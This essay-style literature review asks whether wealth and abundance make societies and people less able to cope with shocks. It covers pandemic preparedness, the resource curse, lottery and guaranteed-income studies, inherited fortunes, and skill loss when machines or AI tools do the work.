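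*Impact of Economic Factor, Percent Vaccination, Healthcare Quality, and Population Density* compares reported COVID-19 deaths per head in 95 countries. Among high-income countries, the richer ones reported fewer deaths per head, but among lower-middle-income countries the richer ones reported more. Better record-keeping in richer countries could account for some of the second pattern, because they would miss fewer deaths. These are simple correlations, so they can't show whether income caused the differences.

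Official preparedness scores were a poor guide to how countries would fare against COVID-19. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both went on to have high death tolls. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) examined 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful relationship between preparedness scores and infection rates, even after adjusting for differences such as income and season. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust caused the difference, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent.

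Countries with high trust also tend to have less corruption and better public services, so trust may not explain the whole result. Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that comfort dissolves solidarity, since Denmark is among the richest and safest countries in the world. But the trust in question is trust in strangers, whereas Ibn Khaldun's asabiyya is loyalty to one's own group.

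South Korea's experience suggests that learning from a small shock also helps a society prepare for a large one. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, killed 38 people there and embarrassed the government, which then changed the law so that it could approve new tests and trace contacts quickly. By the end of 2021 South Korea had reported less than a twentieth as many COVID-19 deaths per head as the United States. Both countries are rich, so wealth can't explain the gap. But South Koreans also wore masks more willingly, and we can't tell from one country how much each factor contributed.

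### Danger and strict norms

The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a society "tight" if it has strong norms and punishes people who break them, and "loose" if it tolerates more deviance. In a survey of 6,823 people in 33 countries, published in 2011, she and her colleagues found that tighter countries tended to have faced more threats, including wars with neighbours, natural disasters, disease and crowding. Gelfand thinks that people in danger need to coordinate, so they become stricter with one another.

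Wealth doesn't explain the pattern well. The tightest countries in the survey included both Singapore, which is rich, and Pakistan, which is much poorer. The loosest included both the Netherlands and the much poorer Ukraine. Gelfand's team also adjusted for national income when they tested the link between threats and tightness. If they are right, a long period of safety would loosen a society whether or not it was rich. The survey can't show this directly, because it compares countries at one time rather than following them as they become safer.

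In 2021 Gelfand and colleagues applied the idea to COVID-19 in 57 countries. They estimated that by October 2020 loose countries had had about five times as many cases per head as tight ones, and almost nine times as many deaths. They adjusted for wealth, inequality, age, population density and type of government, among other things, which makes this one of the more careful comparisons. But it covers only the first ten months of the pandemic. Strict norms can't replace a vaccine, and they are most useful when distancing is the main defence.

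This seems to conflict with Peregrine's finding that participation protected ancient societies. Both can be true, since people can take part in making rules and then enforce them strictly. The shocks also differed. People can slow an epidemic by obeying a simple instruction, but a village whose harvests fail for ten years may need someone to try a new crop.

Loose norms may help with that second kind of problem. Joshua Jackson, Gelfand and colleagues (2019) counted words related to restraint and to freedom in American books and other texts from 1800 to 2000, and concluded that the country's culture had steadily loosened. Looser periods had more patents and trademarks, which they treated as signs of creativity, but also less order, with more household debt and teenage pregnancies. Gelfand and Jesse Harrington had earlier found a similar trade-off when they compared the 50 states.

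The United States became much richer and safer during those two centuries, so the trend can't show whether wealth or safety loosened its norms, or whether either did. Patents are also a rough measure of creativity, because patent law changed and companies learned to file more of them. But if the trade-off is real, a safe society becomes worse at acting together quickly and better at finding new answers, so how well it copes depends on the shock.

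### Has anyone isolated abundance?

None of these studies compares societies that differ in wealth but are alike in inequality, government and age, so they can't show whether abundance itself makes societies cope better or worse with shocks.

| Study | What it adjusts for | What it leaves mixed up with wealth or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Riris and colleagues | Region | Length of the downturn, wealth, government |
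| Formetta and Feyen | People and output near the event | Inequality, government, strength of the hazard |
| Teber and colleagues | People and output near the event; strength of floods and storms in a separate check | Health and education, quality of government |
| Vesco and colleagues | Flood severity, exposure, terrain, income, local development | Income inequality, age of the state |
| Gelfand and colleagues, on COVID-19 | Wealth, inequality, age of the population, type of government | Distance from early outbreaks, recent experience of epidemics |

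None of these comparisons accounts for the age of the state. If states grow more fragile with age, as Scheffer and colleagues found, an old, rich state could be fragile because of its age, and these comparisons would not show it. They also mostly measure deaths, infections and damage over days or months. A society could evacuate its coasts efficiently for decades while failing to repair its finances or replace a bad constitution.

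Wealth that arrives slowly is especially hard to study, because a country usually builds courts, schools and a competent civil service as it grows rich, and these also help it cope with shocks. Researchers can learn more from countries that discovered oil and became rich suddenly, before building these institutions.

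## What does unearned wealth do to countries and people?

Oil wealth seems to help autocrats stay in power, but the evidence that it slows economic growth is weak. People who receive money without working for it usually work somewhat less, but there is little evidence that they become less capable. Windfalls such as oil revenue and lottery prizes are the closest we have to an experiment on abundance without work, though they are still very different from a society in which nobody needs to work.

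### How oil could hurt a country

*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018) defines the resource curse as the harm that oil, minerals or other natural wealth does to a country's economy, society or politics. Researchers have proposed several ways oil or minerals could cause this harm.

Oil can ruin a country's other exporters by raising the value of its currency. Suppose a factory spends 360 crowns making a chair and sells it abroad for $100, which it exchanges for 400 crowns. The country then starts exporting oil, and the government exchanges its oil dollars for crowns to spend at home. If the extra demand for crowns pushes the rate from 4 to 3 crowns per dollar, the factory gets only 300 crowns for each chair and loses 60. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the effect of natural gas exports on manufacturing in the Netherlands.

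A country that loses its factories may not suffer much while its oil lasts. But if those factories also taught skills that spread to other firms, a question van der Ploeg (2011) raises in *Natural Resources*, the country could find it hard to replace its income when the oil runs out.

Resource revenue also gives people something to fight over, because whoever controls a few wells or mines gets most of the money. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) compared Colombian towns during the country's civil war and found that violence rose in oil-producing towns when oil prices rose, and in coffee-growing towns when coffee prices fell. Lower coffee prices cut wages for the many people who work in coffee, which makes it easier for armed groups to recruit. Oil employs few people, so higher prices mainly make the revenue more worth stealing.

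Oil can change politics too. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, defined a rentier state as one that lives on large, regular payments from abroad. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its people productive, and they may demand a say in return for paying. A ruler with oil can leave people untaxed, give them jobs and subsidies, and pay for a large police force.

None of these routes requires citizens to become lazy or disloyal. The dynasties Ibn Khaldun described depended on taxes from farmers and merchants, so they lost revenue when they ruined those groups, but an oil state can ruin both and still collect its oil revenue.

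### Does it slow growth?

*Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1997) found that, over roughly the 1970s and 1980s, countries with high natural-resource exports relative to their output grew more slowly than others. The pattern held after they adjusted for starting income, trade policy, investment and government efficiency. Sachs and Warner later added that resource-rich countries tended to have high prices and to miss out on export-led growth, as Dutch disease would predict.

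They measured resource wealth as resource exports divided by total output, which is a weak measure because it is also high when the rest of the economy is small. Suppose two countries with equal populations each export $10 billion of oil a year. If total output is $200 billion in the first and $20 billion in the second, resource exports are 5 per cent of output in the first and 50 per cent in the second. The second looks much richer in resources, although both export the same amount of oil. If bad government kept the second country's other industries small and still holds back growth, the country will have a high export share and slow growth even if oil does no harm.

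In *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised*, Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008) distinguished resource dependence (resource exports as a share of output) from resource abundance (the value of resources in the ground). Once they accounted for the causes of dependence, it had no effect on growth, while abundance was good for growth. They called the resource curse a red herring. The Broker's *The resource curse hype* explains that, on this view, countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and remain dependent on commodity exports.

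*The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"* (Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke, 2010) argues that this result has serious problems of its own. It identifies an error in the data, objects to several of the statistical methods, and points out that the World Bank's estimates of underground wealth are proportional to a country's current revenue from extraction. A well-run country that explores and pumps more will therefore seem to have more in the ground. In earlier work, the same two economists had concluded that resources directly help growth, but that the harm from the booms and slumps they bring outweighs this benefit.

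*Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2015) reviewed 402 estimates from 33 studies. About 40 per cent of the studies found that natural resources had a negative effect on growth, 40 per cent found no effect and 20 per cent found a positive one. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the paper found weak overall support for the resource curse. *The Paradox of Plenty* (2017), which reviewed 1,419 estimates from 69 studies, found a mild curse in developing countries and none elsewhere. With the best institutions, the curse disappeared and resources could even be a blessing.

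Countries differ in so many ways that comparing places within one country is often more informative. In Brazil, the law gives towns near offshore oilfields a share of the royalties, although most of the drilling and its supply business happens elsewhere. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) found that these towns reported spending much more on housing, schools and health. The windfall didn't make the towns poorer, but residents' living conditions hardly improved, and some of the money seems to have disappeared.

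### Does it keep autocrats in power?

The political evidence is stronger. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed research published since 2001 and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases certain kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) is a strong challenge to the first of these findings. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with one another, so the differences they attributed to oil might have had other causes. Saudi Arabia's history before oil, for example, might explain why it isn't a democracy. Haber and Menaldo instead compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource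 income grew.

Andersen and Ross replied that the long period hides a change in who got the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and prices soared. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to differ before and after that change, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil had made autocracies more durable since then. Researchers who split a period after seeing the results can often find some effect, but this split had a good historical reason, because the rentier theory is about money that reaches the ruler and shouldn't apply when the money goes to a foreign company.

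The evidence on war is less settled. In *Natural Resources and Violent Conflict*, Brunnschweiler and Bulte argue that civil war makes countries dependent on commodity exports, not the other way around. They also find that civil wars are less likely to begin in countries with more resources. The Colombian study avoids this problem because fighting in a particular town doesn't affect world prices, but it covers only one country, where a war was already under way.

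If oil wealth makes autocracies last longer, that counts against Ibn Khaldun and Glubb, who expected riches to bring rulers down. None of the six Gulf monarchies that grew rich on oil and gas has permanently lost power since the boom of the 1970s. But the Shah of Iran fell in 1979 after several years of enormous oil income. The Gulf's wealth is also barely two generations old, so it may be too early to judge Ibn Khaldun's theory there. And a ruling family can stay in power for decades even if its country deals badly with new problems.

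### Nauru, Norway and Kuwait

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres with some 12,000 people. It became independent in 1968 and soon took over its phosphate mines, which gave it one of the world's highest incomes per head by the mid-1970s. Its citizens paid no income tax and got free health care, while workers from Kiribati, Tuvalu and elsewhere did much of the mining.

Nauru's government put part of its phosphate revenue into a trust for the years after the deposits ran out. The trust's managers bought hotels and an office tower in Melbourne, and the country ran an airline whose planes flew mostly empty around the Pacific. Nauru also helped pay for a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks. The trust fell from about A$1.3 billion in 1991 to about A$140 million in 2002, and a creditor took the Melbourne tower in 2004. Mining had stripped most of the island,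 leaving little land to farm. Nauru has since relied heavily on fishing licences and on payments from Australia for holding asylum seekers.

A 1975 survey also found diabetes in about a third of Nauru's adults, many of whom had given up fishing and gardening for imported food. But diabetes is also very common on Pacific islands that were never rich, so money can't be the whole explanation. Nauru's finances collapsed because a few people controlled a huge sum with almost no supervision, and they spent and invested it badly.

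When Norway found a large oilfield in 1969, it had been a parliamentary democracy for decades and had a competent civil service and a varied economy. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and puts the state's oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad, which limits the pressure on its currency. The current budget rule is that the government should spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year on average. The fund passed 20 trillion kroner, or about $2 trillion, in 2025. Norwegians still pay high taxes, so their government needs them to work and has to answer for how it spends their money. A large share have jobs, though they work fairly short hours and take more sick leave than people in most rich countries.

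Because of oil, Kuwaiti citizens have little need to work for private employers. The state charges no personal income tax and employs roughly four in five of the citizens who have jobs. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of the population and do most of the private-sector work. Kuwait has also saved through a fund that dates from 1953. When Iraq invaded in 1990, the country's foreign investments supported the government in exile and Kuwaitis abroad.

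Kuwait only partly fits the rentier theory. Its people pay almost no tax, yet for decades they elected the most assertive parliament in the Gulf, which questioned ministers and blocked laws. Its rulers suspended parliament in 1976, 1986 and 2024, the last time for up to four years. Oil income let them govern without parliament's consent, but citizens still wanted a say in government.

All three countries had far more wealth than their people's work could have produced. They differed in who controlled the money and whether the rest of the economy kept working. Norway also had better institutions before it found oil, so its success doesn't show that a fund and a budget rule would have saved Nauru.

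### What do lottery winners do?

Lottery winners are picked by chance, so they should otherwise resemble people who bought the same number of tickets and lost. This makes lottery prizes much better evidence than oil wealth about the effects of money itself.

In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) used official records to follow lottery players. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor (about $140,000) earned roughly 11,000 kronor less each year. The fall began almost at once and lasted at least ten years. Most winners worked a little less, and few stopped altogether.

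An earlier paper by the same group found that prizes had no clear effect on how long winners lived or how often they were in hospital. Winners' children did no better or worse at school or on tests of ability and character. A later study found that winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives more than a decade afterwards.

American results vary more. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who won the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s and received their prizes in yearly instalments. The winners' earnings fell by about 11 cents for each dollar of prize money. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) used tax records for winners across the United States and estimated a fall of about 50 cents.

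Much of this gap may come from how the effect is calculated. Suppose a woman wins $100,000 and then earns $2,000 less a year. If she spends $20,000 of the prize each year, her earnings have fallen by 10 cents per dollar spent. If she makes the prize last much longer by spending $5,000 a year, they have fallen by 40 cents per dollar. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, point out that lottery studies generally have to infer this spending from a model. Lottery players may also be richer and more willing to take risks than the people a government would want to help.

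### Dividends and casino profits

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019, from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held steady because Alaskans spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. That hiring would offset some of the fall in people's willingness to work. It would not show up in a study of lottery winners, who are too scattered to raise demand in any one place.

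The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing the profits among its members. Each adult received about $4,000 a year in the early years, whether or not they worked. Researchers were already studying 1,420 local children, about a quarter of them American Indian. Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) compared Cherokee children who were still young when the payments began with those who were nearly grown, using their non-Indian neighbours as a comparison group.

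Among the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also reduced the chance that a child would commit a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 per cent. Parents didn't work noticeably less, and they seemed to supervise their children better. In 2018 Akee and colleagues reported that the payments had also made children more conscientious and agreeable, especially those who had started with the most problems.

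This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that unearned money spoils character. But the families were poor, and $4,000 relieved a great deal of strain for them, so it is weak evidence about children who already have plenty. The payments also did some harm. Another study found more accidental deaths among the Cherokee in the months when the tribe paid out large sums.

### A thousand dollars a month

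The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020. Another 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, got $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Texas or Illinois. Their household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by around 40 per cent.

Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

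| Windfall | Size | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts lottery | Yearly instalments | Earnings fell by about 11 cents per dollar |
| Swedish lotteries | One-off prizes | Yearly earnings fell by about 1 per cent of the prize |
| US lotteries, from tax records | One-off prizes | Earnings fell by about 50 cents per dollar |
| Alaska dividend | $1,606 a year in 2019 | Same employment, more part-time work |
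| Eastern Cherokee payments | About $4,000 a year | No clear change among parents |
| US guaranteed-income trial | $1,000 a month for three years | Own income fell by about 16 cents per dollar, household income by about 28 cents |

In this trial, recipients mostly used their free time for leisure. They spent no more time on childcare or self-improvement, and their jobs were no better paid or more pleasant. Supporters of a guaranteed income hope for gains in these areas. Recipients were more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but the share who started a business did not clearly rise. The results are compatible with an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points.

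According to OpenResearch, which ran the study, recipients were 14 per cent more likely to say they had pursued education or job training during the final year. But college records showed no significant effect overall, though the estimates were larger for people in their twenties.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the money made recipients less stressed and less worried about food, but these benefits soon faded. Recipients used hospitals and dentists more without becoming measurably healthier. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely, but most school results didn't change. Akee found a much stronger effect on children among the Cherokee, whose payments were smaller but had no end date.

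Other American trials seem to have more encouraging results for employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, found 30 randomised trials with published employment results. On average, payments in these trials raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. Only four trials paid at least 500 people, and small trials can easily miss or exaggerate an effect. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, says in its memo *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment. Its evidence includes programmes without random assignment and participants' own accounts.

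Estimates of the effect on employment also depend on the data source. In the trial that Vivalt and colleagues studied, employment fell by 2.3 percentage points according to surveys alone, but by 6.6 points according to state payroll records. Payroll records leave out gig and contract work, which may explain part of the difference, but a small study that relies only on surveys could still miss a real fall.

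In poorer countries, cash payments tend to make people work more. A meta-analysis of 72 programmes found that payments raised income, school enrolment and the amount people worked (abstract in Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*). A farmer who can't afford a cow or a sewing machine may use the money to buy one and then have more work to do, whereas the same payment can lead a better-off person to work less.

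### Do fortunes vanish by the third generation?

Many languages have a saying like "shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three generations", in which the founder's grandchildren end up as poor as the founder began. Ibn Khaldun described dynasties following the same course. Financial advisers often claim that 70 per cent of rich families lose their wealth by the second generation and 90 per cent by the third.

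The 70 per cent figure is usually traced to Roy Williams and Vic Preisser, consultants who advised wealthy families. *Preparing Heirs* (2003) draws on their interviews with about 3,250 families, but they published too little about their method or data for anyone to check the figure. The 90 per cent figure may have been calculated from the 70 per cent one, since if 30 per cent of fortunes survive each handover, only 9 per cent survive two and 91 per cent are lost.

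Another common statistic, that only 13 per cent of family businesses last through the third generation, comes from a 1987 study by John Ward of 200 manufacturers in Illinois. He looked at which were still owned by the same family after sixty years. A family that sold its company for a fortune would count as a failure, and most companies of any kind don't last sixty years.

Fortunes can also shrink without anyone becoming lazy. If a founder has three children and each of them has three, each grandchild gets a ninth of the estate, before any losses to taxes or bad investments.

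A land lottery is a much better test of what sudden wealth does to a family. In 1832 Georgia gave away land it was taking from the Cherokee Nation, six years before the army forced most of the Cherokee west. Nearly every adult white man in the state took part, and a winning ticket was worth about as much as the typical man owned. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie followed the winners and losers through census records. In 1850 the winners were still richer on average, so they hadn't simply wasted the land.

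The advantage didn't pass to the winners' descendants, however. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016) found that winners had slightly more children than losers but didn't send them to school more. Their sons grew up no richer and no more literate than the losers' sons, and their grandchildren were no more likely to read or go to school. These results contradict both the belief that a windfall sets a family up for generations and the belief that it ruins the heirs, since the winners' sons did no worse than anyone else.

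The effects of sudden losses also faded. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson (2021) studied white southern families who lost much of their wealth when the Civil War ended slavery. By 1900 the sons of large slaveholders had almost caught up with the sons of men who had been equally rich but had owned fewer slaves. The families' position didn't depend entirely on their money. Connections and marriages probably helped the sons recover.

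Large inheritances lead some people to stop working. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen (1993) used American tax records to test Andrew Carnegie's belief that inherited wealth deadens a son's energies. People who inherited more than $150,000 were about four times as likely to leave the labour force as those who inherited less than $25,000. But someone may retire early because they can afford to, without having lost any energy or ability.

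### Working less and coping less

A nurse who cuts back from five days a week to four may be just as good at handling an emergency. Most of these studies measure hours and earnings, so they show only how much people choose to work. To learn whether money makes people less able to adapt, researchers would have to see how they handle a new problem.

The guaranteed-income trial offers mixed evidence. According to OpenResearch, recipients were 5 per cent more likely than the comparison group to keep a budget, and they were also more likely to move to a different local job market. But when they lost or left work, they went without a job for an average of 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 months for the comparison group. They were more likely to have looked for a job recently, but they sent fewer applications. Over the three years of payments, they built up almost no savings and took on slightly more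 debt.

The end of the payments was a small test of adaptive capacity. In payroll records, the gap in employment and earnings between the two groups narrowed afterwards and was no longer statistically significant, although the estimates were still fairly large. This suggests many recipients could go back to work when they needed to. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues' *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"* describes a follow-up through March 2026 that should give a firmer answer.

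Even a clear result from that follow-up would be weak evidence about a society where people had stopped working. A thousand people who each work 1.3 hours less a week leave a gap of about 33 full-time jobs, spread over 19 counties that include Chicago and Dallas. Other people can easily fill that gap, so shops stay open and taxes still come in, and the recipients' friends still go to work. The recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep up their skills and contacts. Prices, wages and ideas about what makes a respectable adult could all change if everyone received enough to live on for life, and no trial of this kind can measure those changes.

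Countries with large windfalls come closer to a society made rich by AI, but people still do the work there. Kuwait and Nauru brought in foreign workers, and Norway kept its own people in jobs. Alaska pays everyone a dividend, but it is far too small to live on. Nearly all the adults in these studies had gone to school and learned to do a job before the money arrived, so the results can't show what happens to people who grow up knowing they will never need a job.

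## Are skills lost when machines do the work?

People often forget skills they stop using, and students usually learn less when a machine gives them the answers. This is the most direct way abundance could make people less adaptable, and it could happen without any moral decline. But machines can also teach, so the effect depends largely on how people use them.

When machines do the work, people may forget a skill, never learn it, or give it up for another. These have different consequences, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others. A taxi driver who starts using satellite navigation may, after a few years, have forgotten the shortcuts she once knew. Her son, who has used navigation since his first day as a driver, may never learn them. Or both may know fewer streets because they have put their effort into something else, such as learning their passengers' languages.

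### Can a whole society forget?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When European explorers began arriving in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools and other equipment. People on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians lost some of their ancestors' skills. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was only one for every fifteen, and bone tools then disappeared altogether.

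Henrich thinks the island had too few people to keep difficult skills alive. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next person to copy. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that one of them will match or beat the expert. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

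Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577),

where *N* is the number of people learning from one another, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and β is how much learners' results vary. If β is 1, an easier skill with an α of 7 and a harder one with an α of 8 would change as follows:

| People learning from one another | Easier skill | Harder skill |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000 | +0.49 | −0.52 |

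Both skills improve in the larger group. In the smaller one, the easier skill improves, but the harder one gets worse until people replace it with something simpler. The harder skill needs a group of about 1,700 to survive. The smaller group's result fits one feature of the Tasmanian record well, because stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools were disappearing.

Henrich uses Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, to answer the objection that the Tasmanians didn't need the missing tools. People there hunted similar animals in a colder climate, and they used nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps and seven tools to make. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had never lost touch with their neighbours to the north.

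The anthropologist Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, replies that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they did. He thinks people are more likely to lose skills because they change their technology or their way of getting food than because they run out of experts to copy.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) raise a more damaging objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which are harder to make. If a shortage of experts had been the problem, they should have lost those skills first.

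Vaesen and colleagues also show that population size stops mattering in the model if children copy only their parents, or if everyone copies what most people do. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model works as long as some learners seek out the best person to copy, and that people in many societies do this. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups were better at preserving the ability to do a complicated task.

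The evidence from real societies is less favourable to Henrich. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, and only two found that population size mattered. Several found that people make more complex tools where getting food is riskier. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted everyone in a population, when they should have counted only the people who exchange knowledge. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to test. The mechanism is plausible, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it.

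Tasmania was neither rich nor automated, so it can't show that abundance destroys skills. But Henrich's model could apply to a rich society, because *N* depends on how many people practise a skill. If machines took over surgery in a country of 50 million, there might be only a few hundred surgeons left to learn from. Read's explanation fits automation even better. People would drop the skill because machines had replaced it, and this would do little harm as long as the machines worked.

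### Pilots and doctors

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the plane by hand and scan their instruments well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

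The study is small, and the pilots weren't tested before they got used to automation, so some may always have been weak at these tasks. But the pattern fits earlier research. Casner describes a 1971 study in which pilots' cognitive skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of many kinds of task and also found that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones.

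The best-known evidence about AI comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that points out suspicious spots on the screen. For the next few months, patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopies with or without the AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors began using it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

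A drop of this size could mean missed cancers, but AI may not have caused it. Patients in the second period were randomly assigned to have AI used or not, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction. Venet Osmani, who studies AI in medicine, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled from the first period to the second, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed.

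Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is very little time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI constantly may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. In that case they could still find adenomas but weren't looking as hard, which would probably be easier to fix than lost skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

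### Students and programmers

People who are still learning have more to lose from a machine that does the work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, others with a version told to give hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without help.

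During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot, which gave answers, scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, however, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI.

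These students hadn't lost a skill, since the material was new to them. The same is true of the programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious reason to want a bad result. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant.

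The programmers with AI didn't finish the task significantly faster, and they scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards. They did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, and the more capable or curious ones may have asked more questions.

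InfoQ (2026) describes a similar pattern in a ten-week study of 32 students learning another programming tool. Students who relied more on AI to write and fix code got lower grades, while asking for explanations had no clear effect. InfoQ also quotes the writer Tom Smykowski, who objects that Shen and Tamkin measured only how people learn something new. He is right that their experiment doesn't show experienced programmers getting worse, but programmers have to learn new tools throughout their careers, and learning new things is a large part of adaptive capacity.

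There is much less research on other professions. Teachers are a partial exception, but the research measures their students' learning rather than their own skills. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a randomised trial which found that using AI in teaching can undermine learning. Students found the AI-assisted classes less interesting and less important.

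### When AI is the tutor

Several trials published in 2026 tested AI as a tutor and got very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms were asked to use Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons, in a mode meant to guide students through problems. Scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to lift an average student above about 60 per cent of the comparison group. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered the trial's design in advance.

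*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in a two-year study of low-performing students in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The students practised mathematics on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, where an AI tutor could coach them without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier studies had found for Khan Academy without AI. Students rarely used the tutor, and when they did, they seldom had a real conversation about the mathematics. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that most students didn't use it that way.

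In a trial of 2,379 students at the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that an AI tutor seemed to do harm (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so students may have used the tutor in place of exercises and readings that would have taught them more. But the trial included only 30 instructors, so differences between them could have affected the result, and the estimate across all courses was smaller and less certain.

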